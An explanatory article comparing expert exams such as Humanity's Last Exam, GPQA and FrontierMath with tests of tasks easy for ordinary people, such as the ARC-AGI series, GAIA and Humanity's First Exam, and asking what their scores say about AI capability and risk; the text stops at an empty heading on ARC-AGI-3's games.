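# Expert exams and comparisons with ordinary people as measures of AI capability and risk

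## What the two kinds of test are and which risks they are asked about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with fixed scoring rules, that researchers use to compare AI models. Arguments about how capable and how dangerous large language models have become rely heavily on two kinds of benchmark. The first is the expert exam, a set of closed questions written by specialists that most people without the training could not answer. Each question has one short answer that a grader can check. The second kind consists of tasks that ordinary people can do without training, but that models could not do or did not always get right when the test came out.

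A sample question from Humanity's Last Exam, a large expert exam from 2025, is about a small oval bone found on each side of a hummingbird's tail, inside the sheet of tendon where one of the tail muscles attaches. Test-takers must say how many paired tendons this bone supports, and the answer is a single number. An anatomist who works on birds may know it, but most biologists presumably do not. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, accepted only questions that a simple web search would not answer. They write that the questions typically require graduate-level expertise or knowledge of a very narrow topic, including local customs and trivia.

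One game in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is labelled ls20. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can move in four directions, and gets no instructions and no stated goal. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the goal is to carry a symbol across a map to a matching object, transforming the symbol along the way. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, by Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), describes what each level adds in the preview version. On level 1 the player changes the shape of a key until it opens the exit door. Level 2 adds energy that tops up a limited supply of moves, level 3 gives the key a colour as well as a shape, and by level 8 the player sees only part of the map. "Key" and "door" are the researchers' words. The screen shows only coloured shapes, because the designers ruled out letters,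 numbers and recognisable pictures, as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains.

More than 1,200 people played the preview games, and ARC Prize reports that most of them won. For the full release, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen the game before. The highest-scoring model at release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

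Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI developer, sees results like these as a new version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at what people find hard and badly at what people find easy. The Decoder reports his view that AI systems can excel at complex rule-based work such as mathematics and still struggle with problems that people solve without effort. Which test is harder, the hummingbird question or ls20, therefore depends on whether a person or an AI system is taking it.

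### Baselines, saturation and harnesses

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, used as a reference point for models. It depends on which people are tested and how their scores are summarized. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC series, reports that the average test-taker solved 60% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle set that preceded the ARC-AGI-3 games. But at least one person solved each task, so "human performance" could mean either 60% or 100%. When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 with the line "Humans score 100%", it meant that at least one person had solved each game. The figure doesn't show how many games a typical player would win.

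A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish between models. The usual example is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which leading models now score above 90%, according to Phan and colleagues. At that level, a one-point lead may come from luck or mistakes in the answer key. Phan and colleagues also warn that models have gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks within a short time.

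A language model takes in text or images and puts out text. To play ls20, it needs software, called a harness, that turns the game screen into input, controls how much of the earlier play stays in view, and passes the chosen move back to the game. The harness therefore determines what the model sees, remembers and may use during a test. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark does not prescribe how a harness presents the screen, so its builders can use a raw image, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects, a record of what changed, or some mixture of these.

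ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model has selected. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. A model may well score differently under the two, so a reader comparing scores needs to know which harness produced each one.

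The word "harness" causes some confusion. *ARC-AGI-3* said that its official scores would use no harness, on the ground that a truly general system should not need outside help made for the task. But its set-up still had a fixed prompt and a rule that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn, which amount to a minimal harness in the broad sense of the word.

Exams need much less setup. For Humanity's Last Exam, a standard prompt tells the model to reason and then answer, and a second model checks the answer against the key. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted even less setup for *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests whether models get simple tasks right every time. They kept to tasks with a single question and a single reply, so that the results would reflect the model and not the tools around it.

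### Hard for people, or scored against people

A benchmark is human-relative if its score shows how far a model is from the measured performance of a named group of people. This is separate from how hard the tasks are for people. ARC-AGI-3 is human-relative because its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that first-time human players need. Humanity's First Exam is not human-relative, although its tasks are just as much within ordinary people's reach, because a model's score is the share of tasks it gets right, under stricter or looser rules about repeated attempts.

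| | Score gives the share of tasks the model gets right | Score compares the model with a human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks for specialists** | Humanity's Last Exam, as its makers report it | Humanity's Last Exam, with the model's score divided by the experts' score |
| **Tasks for ordinary people** | ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's First Exam | ARC-AGI-3 |

The same questions from Humanity's Last Exam can be used for either kind of test, because a model's score can be reported alone or compared with a human score. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. It gives the best model score on 12 February 2026 as 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is about 54% of the experts' score. The comparison is rough, partly because the 90% comes from a news report. The experts' figure also covers only their own subjects, while the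 model sat the whole exam. The human baseline therefore combines the knowledge of many experts, and no single person would come anywhere near 90% across the exam's more than a hundred subjects.

A model can get a low human-relative score even if it completes every task. ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that won every level but took four times as many actions as the human baseline would score about 6%. Someone who sees only that score may wrongly conclude that the model lost nearly every game.

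### A short history

Today's expert exams go back to MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. As models' scores on it rose, researchers looked for harder questions. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that well-educated people from outside the field struggled to answer even when they could search the web.

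The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, with Hendrycks again among the senior authors. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, and human reviewers looked at a question only after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. Phan and colleagues meant it to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, though they added that it would be far from the last benchmark for AI. The abstract of the journal version, *A benchmark of expert level academic questions* (January 2026), replaces the word "final" with "expert-level".

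The other line of tests starts in 2019 with François Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* and its puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC (now ARC-AGI-1). Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, since a high score on one task may only show how much practice went into it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of the first formal competition, in 2020, scored roughly 20% by brute-force search through a library of hand-made operations. No competition entry passed 50% until 2024.

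GAIA, by Grégoire Mialon and colleagues, applied a similar idea to AI assistants in 2023. Its questions resemble small research tasks that people find simple in principle, such as finding a fact on one web page and combining it with a fact from another.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, and people now needed about 300 seconds per puzzle. The foundation then replaced static puzzles in its main test with games whose rules are unknown to the player. One reason was a suspicion that developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on them, so that a model would no longer have to work anything out during the test. The foundation previewed the games in July 2025 and released the full ARC-AGI-3, with 135 games, on 25 March 2026.

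Kelly (2026) announced the latest test, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026 in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. It launched with 544 prompts. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground without steam rising from them. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Ordinary people can manage both ls20 and the coffee mugs, but the two have little else in common. ARC's designers leave out language and learned knowledge because they want to see whether a player can learn something new. The DeepMind prompts are full of ordinary words and objects, and nobody doubts that the leading models can handle most of them at least some of the time. Kelly and colleagues want to know how often a model that can handle a prompt still gets it wrong.

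### Four questions about risk

"Benchmarks provide the foundation for measuring progress and identifying risks," a researcher says in an article from Texas A&M (2026) about Humanity's Last Exam. The word "risks" covers several different worries, and a score can be relevant to one and useless for another. Most of these worries fall under four questions: whether the model can help someone do harm, whether it can act harmfully on its own, how close it is to replacing human work in general, and whether it will fail at ordinary tasks that people rely on it for.

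A model helps someone do harm if a malicious person trying to make a pathogen or break into a network gets further with it than without it. Expert exams give indirect evidence of this, because a model that answers hard questions in chemistry or biology may supply knowledge that the person lacks. Phan and colleagues barred all content related to weapons of mass destruction from their exam, so a high score on it does not directly measure help with such weapons.

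A model might also do damage through its tools and accounts without a malicious user directing it. To do so, it would need to plan over many steps and have some tendency to act that way. Tests of ability don't measure tendencies, and short exam answers show little about such planning. ARC-AGI-3 is a closer test of the ability, since the foundation designed it around exploring, modelling the surroundings, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a course of action. But its games of coloured shapes include no one a model could harm, so they offer no evidence about whether it would do damage if it could.

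Of these risks, the replacement of human work is closest to ARC Prize's own concern. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and calls the distance between current AI and AGI the "residual gap". It wants its official leaderboard to help the public sense how close the leading models are. But learning like a person is not the same as doing a person's job, and AI could take over a good deal of work while the residual gap remains. The foundation itself holds that models can already automate work wherever they have enough knowledge of a field and an exact check on whether an answer is correct, with programming as the main example. Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on their exam would not, on its own, suggest that a model can do autonomous research or is AGI.

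Kelly and colleagues are concerned with failure at ordinary tasks. They argue that people can hand over automated, urgent or critical work only if they are highly confident that the model will complete it without failures. A firm that lets a model process thousands of invoices unattended, for example, cares about the few in a hundred that the model gets wrong for no apparent reason, and very little about whether it knows about hummingbird tendons.

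This last worry, that a model will let down the people who depend on it, shrinks as models improve. The others grow, because a better model could do more to help a criminal, act on its own or take over someone's job. A model that miscounts coffee mugs may therefore reassure one reader and alarm another, and both reactions may be reasonable. If an exam overstates what a model can do, a government worried about weapons will take too many precautions, and the firm with the invoices will take too few.

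## The case for expert exams

Researchers keep writing harder exams mainly because the old ones become too easy for models. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, now executive director of the Center for AI Safety, released MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model scored less than 10%. Three years later models scored above 90%. When Scale AI announced the first results of Humanity's Last Exam, Hendrycks recalled that few people had predicted this. While the organizers were still collecting questions, Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, had said, "We desperately need harder tests for expert-level models," according to the news site Nukta.

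The Center's stated mission is to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It asks models questions about topics such as hummingbird tendons because, it argues, nobody can judge those risks without knowing what models can do, and the older tests no longer show this.

### Headroom

Headroom is the distance between the best current score on a test and the highest possible score. The older MMLU has little headroom left. On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25.3% in 2025, leaving almost 1,900 questions that a better model could get right. The exam's journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, gives that score a margin of error of plus or minus 1.7 points, so a gain of five points would be hard to attribute to chance.

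Few benchmarks keep that much room for long. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and counted 13 on which the leading models now score above 90%. One of these is GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science exam from 2023.

A hard test doesn't necessarily give new information, which limits the argument for expert exams. Shi and colleagues checked how well they could predict the ranking of models on one benchmark from the rankings on others. Rankings on BigCodeBench, a difficult programming benchmark, were largely predictable. Rankings on benchmarks of more specialized work, such as FinanceAgent and the biology benchmark LabBench, were hard to predict regardless of the benchmarks' difficulty. A new exam that leaves models plenty of room to improve can therefore separate the leading models and still rank them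 in much the same order as existing tests do.

A test can also be too hard to be useful. When every model scores close to zero, a point or two may come from lucky guesses, and Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

### Cheap grading, the same for every model

About three quarters of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam require an exact short answer, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options. Every model gets the same instructions, and the same judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades every answer. The judge must not solve the problem itself or argue for another answer, but it can accept an equivalent form, such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

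Closed exams are far easier to run than tests in which a model uses tools. They need only a prompt, an answer key and a judge, so a university group can repeat a company's test and check whether it gets the same score. For tests with tools, Shi and colleagues needed a separate software adapter for each benchmark and spent more than $300,000 on computing.

The exam is easy to score partly because it leaves out the work that experts find hard to judge in each other. The organizers told reviewers to give a score of zero to any question that asked for a proof, an explanation or a new theory, since nobody could grade the answers automatically. They also excluded questions about what is ethical.

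### Policymakers and specialist knowledge

The organizers also present the exam as a way to inform policymaking, as in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46*. Phan and colleagues hope it will give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing risks and possible rules. Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist who wrote 73 of the public questions, told Texas A&M University that without accurate tests, policymakers may misread what AI systems can do.

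A shared score helps when a company says its new model is a large advance and a critic calls it hype, because both can look at the same questions. But the score comes with no threshold at which a government should act. A minister who learns that models went from 8% to 25% knows that they improved quickly, and still has to find out what harm a malicious user could do with a model that scores 25%.

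Making a pathogen or a chemical weapon requires specialist knowledge that can take years to acquire, and a model that does well in graduate-level biology or chemistry might supply some of it. Hendrycks, Wang and several of their co-organizers had already followed this reasoning in 2024, when they helped build the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity test knowledge that is related to dangerous work but that the designers judged safe to publish.

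### How the organizers made the exam

The call for questions went out in September 2024 with a prize pool of $500,000. The prize was $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Contributors came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

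Before contributors could submit a question, the organizers' software tested it on several leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more if the question had no images. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions passed. Some attempts were probably revised versions of the same question, since the organizers encouraged contributors to change a question (by adding answer choices, for example) when a model had reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

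A model may fail a question only because the question is confusing, so people reviewed the questions next. In the first round, specialists with a graduate degree in the field gave each question one to three reviews, scored it from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. In the second round, the organizers and the most thorough first-round reviewers chose which questions to keep. According to the journal version, there were 6,000 candidate questions after the first round.

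The organizers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes, and they didn't expect reviewers to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five. They therefore did much of the checking after the launch in January 2025. Scale AI and the Center offered rewards for reports of serious errors until 21 March. The organizers also hired students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full. They looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, and removed those that were easy to look up. The launch version had 3,000 public questions, and 2,500 remained after the clean-up. In a final audit, experts still disputed about 15% of the answers.

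The organizers also kept a set of questions private. Anyone can download the public ones, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest it had been trained on the answers.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the public exam, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%. Contributors also wrote questions on classical ballet, chess and law, and the reviewers' instructions allowed a few on film and television.

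### The scores

The organizers used the first four models in the table, among others, to filter the questions, which partly explains these models' low scores. The last column shows how far each model's stated confidence was from its success rate.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 |
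| o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions, after release) | 13.4 | 80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (after release) | 7.8 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (after release) | 21.6 | 72 |
| GPT-5 (after release) | 25.3 | 50 |

Scores also depend on the version of the exam. The Center for AI Safety reported a score of 9.4% for DeepSeek-R1 at launch, before the organizers removed the faulty and searchable questions. The later paper reports 8.5%.

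Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of 2025. Progress was a little slower. At the end of January 2026, the best score on the leaderboard was Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). In February, Gemini 3 Deep Think reached the 48.4% that Live Science reported, and Texas A&M University places Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at around 40% to 50%. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best score is presumably higher now.

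The best score at launch was DeepSeek-R1's 9.4%, which left about 91 points of headroom. Even by the February figure, models gained 39 of those points in 13 months. The usable headroom was smaller than 91 points, because a model can't reliably match wrong answers in the answer key. Hendrycks said at the launch that he could not predict how quickly models would advance, and the exam seems to be following the same path as MATH, though somewhat behind it.

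The overall score also hides large differences between subjects. Among the text-only questions, o3-mini got 18.6% right in mathematics, 10.0% in biology and medicine, and 5.2% in the humanities. Its lead over the other early models came mostly from mathematics and physics. The score for biology and medicine, which is based on about a ninth of the exam, is therefore more relevant to concerns about biological weapons than the total.

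Part of the improvement comes from letting models reason for longer before they answer. The journal version groups reasoning models' answers by how many tokens (word fragments) the models produced. Accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time that number doubles, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then starts to fall.

### What the calibration error measures

A model has to state a confidence between 0% and 100% with every answer. Phan and colleagues score these confidences using a method from *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on making image classifiers more reliable. Weather forecasts can be judged by the same idea. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days, it should rain on seven of them.

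In the formula, *C* is the stated confidence:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(P(\text{correct} \mid C = c) - c\right)^2\right]}$$

To calculate the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, researchers group answers with similar confidence and find the share of correct answers in each group. They square the gap between that share and the stated confidence, average the squared gaps over all answers and take the square root.

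Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and 10 are right. The calibration error is 90 minus 10, or 80 points. Now suppose the stated confidence is 90% for half of the answers, of which 10% are right, and 50% for the other half, of which 40% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 80 and 10 points. Their average is 45, but the calibration error is 57 because squaring the gaps gives more weight to the larger one.

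A model can score badly on accuracy and perfectly on calibration. If it got 5% of the questions right and gave its confidence as 5% each time, its calibration error would be zero. No model came close to this at launch. GPT-4o got 2.7% right with a calibration error of 89 points, which is only possible if its stated confidence averaged around 80% or more.

GPT-5's calibration error is much lower, at 50, but some of the fall from 89 follows from getting more answers right. A model whose stated confidence was always 90% and that got 25% of answers right would have an error of 65. The further drop from 65 to 50 must come from GPT-5's stated confidence, which was either lower or better matched to the questions it could answer.

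The grading may make models look worse than they are. The judge is instructed to record 100% when an answer doesn't include a confidence figure, so a model that often left the figure out would get a high error for ignoring the format, not for overconfidence.

For someone worried about reliability, these numbers may matter more than accuracy. A user who asks a question at the edge of a specialist field usually can't check the answer and has only the model's confidence to go by. At launch, that confidence was close to worthless on questions this difficult. It may have been more useful on ordinary questions, because the organizers had picked questions that models fail.

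### What GPQA and FrontierMath add

GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions. David Rein and colleagues gave each one to specialists who had not written it, then to skilled outsiders with unlimited time and web access. They wanted questions that the specialists got right and the outsiders got wrong. GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that best met this standard. GPQA gives firmer evidence than Humanity's Last Exam that its questions need expertise, because Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions against models and nobody systematically tested them on educated outsiders.

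Rein and colleagues were concerned with a safety problem. If models come to know more than the people who supervise them, the supervisors will need ways to tell true answers from false ones. Researchers can test such methods using questions that a specialist can answer and an outsider can't. The outsider acts as the supervisor and judges a model's answers, and the specialist's answer key shows whether the outsider was misled. The questions remain useful for this even after models answer nearly all of them correctly, because they only need to be hard for the outsider.

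Elliot Glazer and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, published FrontierMath in 2024. It contains several hundred original problems by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a computer program can check, so no model has to grade it. The designers also wanted a model to have less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics. By comparison, blind guessing succeeds 20% of the time on a five-choice question in Humanity's Last Exam.

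Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath's problems private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also harder for outsiders to find mistakes. The benchmark also covers only mathematics, so it can show how far models have come in that field but is of little use to a government that wants to know about their abilities in chemistry.

### What a score leaves open

Humanity's Last Exam banned questions on weapons of mass destruction, although fear of such weapons is a major reason people want to measure specialist knowledge. Nukta reported when the organizers called for questions that some people consider the subject too dangerous for AI to study. The ban also had a practical purpose, because the organizers planned to publish thousands of questions with their answers, and a set of good questions about weapons would itself be a hazard.

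A high score shows that a model has a great deal of specialist knowledge, but because of the ban, the argument from misuse depends on the assumption that this knowledge extends to the subjects the exam leaves out. That assumption is reasonable for general chemistry and biology, since much of the background is shared. Even so, the score doesn't show whether the model would refuse a dangerous request or whether its answers would help someone in a laboratory.

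A low score was no more reliable as a guide to risk. Leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU when they scored in single digits on Humanity's Last Exam. If a would-be attacker mostly lacks knowledge taught in an ordinary university course, a model could help without knowing specialist facts such as those about hummingbird tendons. The exam is therefore better for tracking how fast models' specialist knowledge is growing than for warning when they become useful for misuse.

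A high score would not prove a model capable of research, as the exam's makers concede, because the questions are already formulated and have known answers. A researcher has to find a question worth asking, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and decide whether to carry on. The Center for AI Safety says that a high score would not demonstrate "agential skills", roughly the ability to pursue a goal over many steps.

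Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who wrote the University of Sydney article, go further and argue that an exam taken by an AI system measures only its performance on that exam. They say we can expect a student who passes the bar exam to be a competent lawyer because, in people, the knowledge behind the answers carries over to the job. In their view, rising AI scores show only that models have got better at the kind of question on the exam.

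They are right that nobody should read a model's score as if a person had earned it. But "only performance on the exam" is probably too strong. Shi and colleagues compared results across 54 benchmarks, which ranged from software engineering to finance and included a version of Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others, and a single shared factor explained most of the variation. The sample was small, with eight models from three companies, and it mixed large models with much cheaper ones, which makes a shared factor easier to find. The analysis also compares tests only with other tests, so it can't show whether a model would make a good lawyer.

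The case that Hendrycks and his colleagues make for the exam depends only on its scores tracking how much models know, in a form everyone can check, for as long as models have room to improve on it. In the journal version of their paper, they say they intend the exam to speed up the move to benchmarks of more dynamic and open-ended abilities.

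## The case for measuring the gap with ordinary people

Someone who plays chess well can probably learn many other things, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have learned it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this inference fails for machines, because a machine may have acquired its skill in some other way. The same doubt applies to a model that knows about hummingbird tendons.

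His main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In the 1970s many researchers expected a winning chess program to need planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, since people use all of these when they play. Deep Blue's engineers took a shortcut by having it search through possible moves. The resulting machine could only play chess, and what the engineers had learned was of little use outside similar board games.

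### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill for a system by building in knowledge about the task, which he calls priors, or by supplying more training data. To show how little such skill may mean, he describes a program that stores situations with good responses and handles a new situation by copying the response from the most similar stored one. Developers can generate as many situations as they like, so such a program could play any given video game, but nobody would expect it to cope with a different one.

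His example from modern machine learning is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

Chollet accepts that a test of skill such as chess is the right test for someone who only wants a chess machine. He objects to using tests of skill for systems such as self-driving cars and household robots, which will meet situations their developers did not plan for. For these he wants to measure "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before.

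Chollet's standard requires more than unpublished questions. Humanity's Last Exam kept some questions private to detect memorized answers. But a private question about bird anatomy still belongs to a subject covered in textbooks, and training on those textbooks prepares a model to answer it. By Chollet's standard, answering it is not a new task, even if the model has never seen the question.

### Learning a lot from a little

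Chollet's alternative is to define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of knowledge and practice. In slightly simplified notation, his formula for the intelligence of a system is:

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The average runs over all tasks *T* in a chosen range. For each task, *θ* is the level of skill required and *ω* is the value we place on it. The sum runs over the courses of practice *C* that would bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability *p*. *GD* stands for generalization difficulty, which is high when the simplest program that fits the practice examples would fail the test. *P* stands for priors and *E* for experience.

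Chollet measures priors and experience by how much of a solution they supply. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well is 1,000 bits long. If a learner's existing knowledge supplies 400 of those bits, its priors are 0.4. A quick learner might then need experience worth 0.2, which makes the denominator 0.6. A slow learner with the same priors may have to see the same thing several times to learn it fully, and Chollet counts each repetition from which it learns more. If its experience adds up to 0.8, the denominator is 1.2, and it gets half the quick learner's score for equal skill at an equally difficult task.

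Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests and says that other definitions may be valid for other purposes.

It also leaves out the cost of computing, which he mentions as another kind of efficiency that researchers could add. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles differ more than 1,000-fold in efficiency, and treats this as support for his theory. The support is indirect because the survey compares performance with cost, and a system could be cheap to run even if its score came from practice on a million similar puzzles.

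### Core knowledge

To compare two learners fairly, we need to know what each of them started with. Measuring everything that a person or a model already knows is impractical, so Chollet recommends tasks that draw only on knowledge every test-taker presumably has. He takes his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people are born with:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and affect each other only by contact.
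- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has basic geometry, such as distance, direction, and inside and outside.

The ARC tests look bare because they leave out things whose meaning people have to learn, such as words, arrows and pictures of cats. ARC-AGI-3 also excludes conventions such as green for "go". A model trained on most of the internet should therefore get little help from that training on a test about blue squares that stop when they touch red ones.

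Psychologists have not settled what is innate, and Chollet admits that his puzzles may not capture it well. Adults also use more than core knowledge. Someone who has played a lot of video games will probably guess sooner that an object in ls20 works like a key, even though nothing on the screen looks like one.

Chollet compares machines with people because he doesn't think any intelligence is general in an absolute sense. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, for instance, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Their abilities cover the range of tasks in human life, and he thinks this is the only range we can meaningfully test at present.

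### GAIA's case against ever harder questions

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) gives more practical reasons to distrust expert exams. Models were already close to solving tests that most people would fail, so difficulty for people had become a poor guide to difficulty for models. Harder questions are also harder to grade. If only a few people can solve a mathematics problem, few can check a model's solution, and no stronger model is available to judge it when the strongest model is taking the test.

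GAIA uses tasks that are simple to understand but tedious to carry out, with short answers that are easy to check. One question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The test-taker must find out which group of NASA astronauts the smaller one belonged to, then which member of that group had spent the least time in space, and how many minutes that was. No step requires expertise, but a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong.

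GAIA has 466 such questions. People answered 92% correctly, taking about 6 minutes on the simplest and 17 on the most complex. GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser) answered 15% correctly overall and none at the hardest of the three levels, even though the researchers picked suitable plugins for it by hand.

Within two years, that gap shrank from 77 points to about 27. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists a score of 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, on GAIA's 165 public validation questions. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ. Newer models presumably do better.

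Chollet would want to know how the models improved. GAIA's questions involve language, web pages and spreadsheets, and developers have worked hard to train models to use these. A rising score could therefore come from skill gained in that training as easily as from a better ability to adapt. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to use an AI assistant, since the model answers the astronaut question either way, but it matters to someone who wants to predict how the model would do on a task unlike any in its training.

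### What the gap is supposed to show about risk

Chollet wrote his paper to guide research, not to assess danger, but his distinctions bear on risk. He ranks systems by the kind of novelty they can handle. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs has local generalization, because it handles new examples of the kind of thing it was built for. A robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would have broad generalization, because no developer can foresee every kitchen. People generalize further, to entirely new kinds of task.

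A system capable only of local generalization may work well for months and then fail when conditions change, and the failure can't be predicted from its earlier record. Chollet cites the finding that 30 million recorded driving situations were not enough to teach a model to drive by imitation. A test that uses only unfamiliar tasks could reveal this weakness before anyone relies on the system.

The gap may also help predict where models will become capable next. The ARC Prize Foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that current models' reasoning is tied to what they know about a field, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. If so, models should become capable in fields where companies have paid for data and for automatic ways to check answers, and a regulator could track that spending. A system without this limitation could become capable in a field that no company had prepared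 it for. A model with the limitation is not necessarily safe, since it may do harm in a field it knows well.

ARC Prize also claims that its tests can show when AI systems have gained a new kind of ability. The evidence for this comes from its puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

The original ARC had 1,000 puzzles, of which 200 were private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of starting and output grids as examples. In one puzzle, a red shape moves across the grid until it touches a blue one. The solver then gets a new starting grid and has to choose the size of the output grid and fill in every cell. Under the 2019 rules, the solver had three attempts, and an attempt failed if any cell was wrong.

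From 2019 to 2024, developers made language models much larger and trained them on far more text. Scores rose on most benchmarks but changed little on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize reports that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on it in March 2026. ARC-AGI-1 scores rose when OpenAI built o1 and o3, models that work through a problem at length before they answer. After o3's results in December 2024, ARC Prize claimed that something new had arrived, and it now describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark at that time to pinpoint the arrival of "fluid reasoning", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge.

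ARC-AGI-1 does seem to have registered a real change, because reasoning models went on to power the programming tools that many companies now use. The claim that it was the only benchmark to do so is harder to accept. Humanity's Last Exam came out the following month, and o1 scored 8.0% on it against GPT-4o's 2.7%, even though the organizers had used both models to filter the questions. That exam would also have shown that reasoning models were ahead. But scores on the ARC puzzles had stayed low for five years while models grew, which made it easier to see that the improvement came from a new method and not from more training data. This is still a single case, and ARC Prize's fullest account of it dates from more than a year later.

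In ARC-AGI-2, a solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out from the examples what a symbol stands for. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with a score of 24%, far below the 85% needed for the grand prize.

Chollet had already pointed out a weakness of this format in 2019. Each answer is marked right or wrong, so the score doesn't show how quickly the solver learned. He suggested letting the solver try, get feedback and try again, and then measuring how much feedback it needed. He also proposed testing game-playing systems on unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 combines the two ideas.

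### The games of ARC-AGI-3

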